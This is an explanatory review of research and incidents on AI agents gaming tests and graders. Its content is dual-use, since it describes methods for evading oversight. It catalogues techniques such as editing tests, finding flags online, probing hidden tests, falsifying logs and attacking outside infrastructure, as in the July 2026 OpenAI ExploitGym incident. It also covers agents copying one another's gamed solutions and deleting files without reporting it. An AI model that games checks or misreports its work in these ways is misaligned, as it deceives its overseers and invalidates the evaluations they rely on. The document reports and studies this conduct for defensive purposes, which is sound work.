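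Gradient corrections apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each reward, subtracting *f* and dividing by *J* so that the reward is right on average. For the checker in the running example, an accepted output would earn 1.06 and a rejected one −0.06. If *J* is small, the corrected rewards become large and noisy. The correction has to come after the comparison with the group, which would otherwise cancel it.

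The version in the table needs only the rate of false rejections, which developers can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. With real checkers, this version improved on an uncorrected rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed on wrong answer keys, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates, because average rates don't show which answers are wrong. Nobody had tested gradient corrections on exploitable errors when Gupta and Joshi wrote their survey.

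Closing one loophole may just lead the model to another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and each time the model exploited a different one. The retrained judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* has the same weakness. The stricter logic check is more general because it presents the same puzzle in an equivalent form, in which a real rule still works but a list of labels doesn't.

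Developers can often find weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them against both sets of tests. The tasks where this revealed errors were largely the same ones where training later rewarded failing programs (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the rewards for failing programs.

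Occasionally using a trusted checker usually doesn't stop a model from exploiting the faulty one. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, most models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and no longer influenced training, so the models learned only from the trusted checker. Moya and colleagues' audit correction acts directly on the wrong answers that the checker accepted, but it too has been tried only on small tasks.

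Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Results from Qwen may understate or overstate the harm that wrong rewards do to other models. Random errors hurt Llama-3.1-8B more than Qwen, but Llama mostly did not game the tests, even after learning from solutions that gamed them.

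## Experiments on agents that game their tests

Most of the models in those training experiments could influence the checker only through the answers they wrote. A coding agent can also open files, edit programs, run commands and sometimes search the web, so it may be able to change the checker or look up the expected answer. An agent *games* a test when it gets the checker's approval without achieving the intended property.

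An agent can write a wrong program that passes its tests without gaming them. In the online shop example, an agent that mistakenly starts free shipping at $60 still passes because the tests only check orders of $20 and $80. If another agent stores the two expected fees and returns them without calculating anything, its program is also wrong and also passes, but that agent has gamed the tests.

More tests would reject both programs without showing which agent had gamed its tests. To find that out, someone has to look at the code or the record of what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting gaming on programming problems: extra tests hidden from the agent, LLM judges, and a check for edits to the test files. The LLM judges recognized clear cases very well, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

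In unclear cases, whether a model gamed its test depends on how people read the instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess, and left a strong chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined the model's ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted them as part of its ability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models described their own attempts at gaming as wrong less than half the time, perhaps partly because they had misunderstood what was allowed.

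### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but a language model has altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require 3 when the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 2 and 3 for the same input.

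The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test is flawed, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore counts as gaming, without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that either the original fix or the unchanged program could pass. The final set has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

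GPT-5, the strongest of the 2025 models tested, gamed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer it required. More capable models generally gamed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

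The rates also depended heavily on the setup. The table shows how often models gamed conflicting tasks before and after two changes.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | o3: over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | o3: 49% to 12% |

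The option to stop had a large effect, which suggests that the default setup explains part of the high rates. Agents already had instructions to stop at a flawed test, but after each failed submission the software returned a list of failed tests and waited for another attempt. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly gamed by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from writing code to suit the tests they had read.

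These figures measure *propensity*, how often an agent games a test when honest work can't pass. How often it games tests in ordinary use also depends on how common such tests are. If 2% of an agent's everyday tasks had contradictory tests and it gamed 54% of those, it would game about 1% of all its tasks for this reason. If 10% of tasks had such tests, it would game about 5%. Most of the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified were requirements missing from the task description, not contradictions, and agents may respond differently to missing requirements.

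Agents also game tasks that they could solve honestly. Zhong and colleagues had LLM judges look for gaming in successful attempts at the original tasks, read some of the flagged attempts, and found that most were gaming. The judges recognized 86–89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench, which *EvilGenie* also used, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the projects are larger. In one case they missed, the agent followed an altered test and described this as "backward compatibility", a common and legitimate reason to preserve old behavior.

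### Instructions not to game

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studied gaming on tasks that agents could solve honestly. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models from seven developers 23 challenges from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each challenge, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. The checker only compares the submitted string with the correct flag, so an agent passes whether it exploited the weakness or found the flag online.

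Every model attempted every challenge once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention gaming. The standard prompt asked for a legitimate solution and prohibited searching the web for the answer or reading it from the test system's files. The severe prompt listed prohibited actions, said the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. An LLM judge and a pattern-matching program examined all 1,518 runs, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

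| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted gaming | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved gaming | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Runs that passed without gaming | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The standard column omits Grok 4.20, which mostly ended its runs there without taking any action.

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models gamed at least one challenge. The other, an older DeepSeek model, passed no challenges. Earlier audits of Cybench had found gaming in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues got higher figures partly because they also counted failed attempts and searches that merely named the challenge or its competition.

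The baseline figure shows how misleading the scores were, but it is weak evidence that models break rules, because that prompt left agents free to search the web. The 8.5% under the severe prompt is better evidence. In seven of those runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Both prompts prohibited web searches and searches of the test system's files, but the instructions worked much better against web searches. Runs with web gaming fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe prompt, while runs that probed the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't probed the system at baseline did so under the severe prompt. Some agents may have switched methods, but with one run per challenge, the evidence is weak.

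Kouremetis (2026), an abridged account on Dreadnode's website also titled *Every Model Cheats*, says that the prompts increased gaming in four models. The full paper doesn't support that conclusion. Even without gaming, 18.9% of a model's results changed between prompts, so a difference of up to four challenges could easily be chance. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted gaming on seven challenges at baseline and 16 under the standard prompt. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the model gamed no challenges under the severe prompt.

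Models solved more challenges honestly when told not to game. At baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, eight of them without gaming. Under the standard prompt, it passed 20, all without gaming. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the share of passes achieved without gaming alongside the overall pass rate, but at baseline that share greatly understated what this model could do.

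Instructions are very easy to add, but the two studies show that their effect varies by model and task. Wording matters in older models too. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that an instruction not to cheat produced the most runs with no attempt at gaming. But when models did try under that instruction, they succeeded more often than under some other prompts because they acted more decisively.

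A developer also can't prohibit a method that nobody has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. One purpose is to test whether prompts prevent exploits that their writers didn't anticipate.

### Copying a teammate

An agent that rarely games tests when working alone may start after seeing another agent succeed by doing so. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, much as in *ImpossibleBench*, and the instructions prohibited gaming it. Agents on a team could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected.

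Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which gamed the test 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents gamed it in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 gamed the test when their instructions included that sentence, but only four of 68 team agents with an empty record did when theirs omitted it.

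Of the agents that saw an accepted gamed solution in the record, 94% gamed the test, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted gamed solution raised gpt-4.1's gaming rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a gamed solution and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its developer can't assume this holds everywhere, because another study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied gaming far more often than GPT-5.5.

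Rejecting a gamed solution made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only its label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, and most agents copied even a solution marked as rejected. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 gamed solutions. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) gamed the test after seeing a gamed solution in the record, nearly always marked as rejected.

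Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may treat acceptance as permission, which fits the effect of the labels and of the sentence about passing code. The second is that the record shows agents how to game the test. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's gamed code was the only example of something that passed, and agents could still read it after it was marked as rejected. This suggests removing such code from what other agents can read, as well as rejecting it.

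Telling agents about the fault also helped. A note in the record that the test was wrong cut copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. A teammate's warning in the team chat worked well if it came before the gamed code was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents gamed the test when the gamed code had no label, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

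Gaming carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted gamed solution gamed the second problem 70% of the time, even when its record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the code of six neighbors, without labels, and planted one agent that always gamed the test. On the first problem, the share of agents gaming it rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents gamed it. The planted example was therefore not enough by itself to make other agents game the test, and because the results differed so much between the two problems, these rates may not apply to other work.

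A checker's error rate measured on isolated agents can greatly underestimate its error rate on a team that shares its work. The formulas for choosing among many outputs assume that the outputs are independent, but when agents copy each other's accepted work, one false acceptance makes others more likely. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar copying through a shared library of accepted proofs.

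### From gamed tests to other misbehavior

Vaid's agents used models that no longer learned from their results. When a model does learn to game its tests during training, this may also affect how it behaves in situations unrelated to tests. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first trained a model on artificial documents about gaming tests, then used reinforcement learning on gameable coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

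The researchers repeatedly tested the model for other misbehavior, using six evaluations. Some consisted of ordinary questions. Others gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or cooperate with people who wanted to steal data, and one gave it realistic programming work that it could sabotage. The model's misbehavior scores rose on all six at about the point in training when it began gaming more than 2% of its attempts.

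Three changes reduced the spread. The simplest was to prevent the gaming, which a comparison run on the same tasks did by discouraging it. Another was to make safety training more varied. Standard safety training, mostly on chat, had left a model that behaved well in conversation but could still misbehave when acting as an agent.

The third change was a single line in the training prompt saying that gaming was acceptable. The model still learned to game the tests, but this affected its other behavior less. In a passage quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the researchers suggest that the text models learn from associates gaming with bad intentions, so a model that learns to game may also take on other behavior that goes with those intentions. On their account, telling the model that gaming is acceptable breaks this association.

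With that prompt, the checker still rewards programs that don't work. The prompt changes what a model learns from gaming that the developer has failed to prevent, whereas the prompts in Dreadnode's study told a finished model not to game its tests.

The experiment shows that gaming can cause wider misbehavior, but not that it usually does. The artificial documents made the model more likely to discover the exploits, and the released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misbehavior on the same evaluations. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* separately found that training a model on fairly harmless examples of gaming made it more willing to game tasks in ways that caused serious harm and evaded oversight.

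Penalizing the gaming that a monitor detects during training may teach the model to game in ways that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes directing what the model learns from detected gaming into a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In the paper's experiments, deleting these parameters could also remove gaming that the monitor hadn't detected, while the model still learned the task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

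### Rates in late 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they game tasks. The AI testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its gaming benchmark covers 20 models. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent gamed the task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 62.8%, and that xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

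According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. They cover three kinds of gaming: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. An agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

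This definition is broader than the one in *ImpossibleBench*, and the tasks are different, so the drop from GPT-5's 76% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't measure progress. Small differences between models on the tracker are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that gamed one of 25 scenarios 20% of the time and never gamed the others would also score 0.8%.

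A low score could mean that a model rarely games tasks, or that it recognizes a test and behaves better there. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes them harder for a model to learn in training, but a model could still notice that a situation looks artificial. The same two explanations apply to any low score under Dreadnode's severe prompt, where agents read that someone was monitoring them. To separate the explanations, testers could put the same opportunity for gaming into tasks that look more and less like tests, and compare how often models game each kind.

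Recognizing a test doesn't always prevent gaming. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra in the prompt that the chess task was an evaluation, but it still used the chess program in every game until the instructions defined its ability. Low rates of gaming may also depend on how hard the tasks are. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 models had rates from 0% to 13.9%, and models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

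## Gaming found in real evaluation runs

Evaluators have also found gaming in runs meant to measure something else, such as how well models fix bugs, by reviewing the logs of what each agent did. Nobody designed these runs to tempt the agents, so the behavior is less likely to be a product of the setup. But these runs have no comparison group, nobody knows how many chances to game each agent had, and reviewers have to recognize methods they didn't anticipate.

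### Reviews of old logs

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of old logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. A language model searched the logs for gaming, and people checked each gamed pass before CAISI reported it.

| Benchmark | How agents gamed it | Share of logs with a gamed pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
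| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Causing the required effect without using the intended weakness | At least 4.8% |

CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, has the highest rate partly because a few of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found.

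The Meerkat study, another audit of Cybench, found gaming in 3.4% of successful runs. CAISI's 0.3% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of all logs, including those of failed runs. CAISI found four gamed passes on Cybench, which implies roughly 1,300 logs. If a quarter of those runs had succeeded (an invented figure), the same four cases would be 1.2% of successful runs.

Including logs from older models also lowers the overall rate without changing how any model behaves. Three of CAISI's four cases came from GPT-5 and one from o3, while older models such as GPT-4o had none. If GPT-5 had attempted each of the 40 challenges once, its own rate would have been 7.5%. For similar reasons, neither audit's rate is comparable with the 37.1% of passes in Dreadnode's experiment, which used newer models.

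The audits also used different detectors, and a gaming detector is itself a checker that can be wrong. Reviewers can discard honest runs that the detector flagged, but they don't see the gamed runs it missed, so CAISI's figures are lower bounds.

Some gaming is hard to detect because the agent doesn't mention it. According to CyberScoop, all five models that UK AISI tested on cybersecurity challenges tried to game them. The models often didn't reason about it in writing, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked, so a detector has to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

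Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, which doesn't require breaking a rule. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install software, and o3 used it to read a later version of the code it was supposed to fix. CAISI counted this as cheating, though a reviewer who counted only broken rules might not have.

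Agents tried to game evaluations much more often than they succeeded. Every model whose logs CAISI searched for guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. The rate of gamed passes therefore depends on how hard the benchmark is to game as well as how often agents try.

### Scoring a gamed pass

When reviewers find a gamed pass, they can count it as a failure, count it as a success, discard the run, or repeat it with the loophole closed. The choice usually makes little difference when gaming is rare, but it can determine the result when gaming is common.

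METR, an independent research organization, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in hours of human expert work, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure, in which an agent attempts each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

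In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more gaming by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* and R&D World report the results under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
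| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and discarding the gamed runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores gamed runs. Suppose that in six attempts at a 20-hour task, a model succeeds legitimately twice, games the task three times and fails once. Its success rate is 33% if gamed runs count as failures, 67% if the evaluator discards them, and 83% if they count as successes. An evaluator would estimate a time horizon below 20 hours from the first figure and above 20 hours from either of the others.

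Counting gamed runs as successes assumes that the model would have solved all of those tasks honestly, counting them as failures assumes that it would have solved none, and discarding them assumes that the remaining runs are representative. The last assumption is doubtful if the model games mainly on hard tasks. METR's standard rule is sensible for measuring how often a model does the work as intended. But like a test suite's false rejections, it can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

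Rerunning the affected questions avoids some of this guesswork. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects its scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. An improved detector found 11 unintended solutions in the results of a multi-agent version of the system. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran those questions, and the system still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

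For a single-agent version, the improved detector found three cases that the first had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without repeating the runs, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic reports that the same detector found nine more cases for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. These small corrections show that scores already screened for gaming can still include gamed results.

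The corrections accompanied Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.6 recognizing that it was taking BrowseComp. A model that recognizes a benchmark and can search the web can look for the answers instead of researching the question. Blocking pages known to leak answers helps, but the model may still reach leaks that evaluators haven't found.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning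 and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model, and most of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of starting the message board, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Much of their later work went into trying to learn how the grader worked and fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so it would have accepted the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score."

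METR thinks the agents carried out the attack mainly to get information about the grader, while OpenAI describes searching for solutions online as a main reason. Both motives could have been present, and OpenAI also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader.

In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This happened after the period METR investigated.

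A pass on ExploitGym was meant to show that an agent could exploit a particular weakness, but it stopped showing this once agents could produce flags another way. Some agents kept working after they had a flag that would have passed, so a failure didn't show that an agent couldn't get past the grader. The agents also shared discoveries, so their results weren't independent measurements of one model's ability.

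Faulty tasks contributed to the incident, as they do to errors in other benchmarks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, so agents had no honest way to pass a task that couldn't be solved through that weakness.

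METR had to rely on fallible checkers too. It had about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. These AI reviewers missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of logs in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the reviewers were deliberately deceptive.

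METR found at least 96 logs in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of an action. All of these were small, obvious tests, though METR might have missed subtler cases. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated grader, not people.

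One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. In a safety case, developers can no longer assume that agents will stay separate because they have no official way to communicate, or that they will leave the grader alone because the instructions rule out other approaches. The incident doesn't show how often such behavior occurs. Its 700 participants influenced one another, so they can't be counted as independent cases. METR's main set of logs also came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so it can't show what share of all agents would use it.

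OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. Agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason. A rate from these runs would therefore be a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. People investigated this incident because its effects were serious, and similar behavior with milder effects could have gone unnoticed. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

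### Protecting graders

The simplest protection is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. In CAISI's runs on SWE-bench Verified, five models edited test files, but none of the edits worked because the system restored the original files before grading. However, o4-mini still passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem.

Hiding the tests can help, unless the grader's responses reveal them. According to eWeek, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests in METR's evaluation. An evaluator therefore has to limit what agents can learn from feedback as well as which files they can open. CVE-Bench's developers have released a version that closes several other loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt those changes.

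CAISI also recommends stating the rules clearly and reviewing logs with AI tools, because it found that spot checks may miss rare gaming. If 0.3% of logs contain a gamed pass, a random sample of 100 has a 26% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires about 1,000 logs, even if the reviewers recognize every case.

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym and began isolating its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also expanding its use of graders that consider how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

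OpenAI has published little evidence on how well the new measures work. In preliminary tests on ExploitGym, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. But OpenAI already had those safeguards before the incident and hadn't applied them to these evaluations, so the result doesn't measure the effect of stricter isolation or the new graders.

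OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitor.

Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but decided the run didn't need to stop. Under the new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm.
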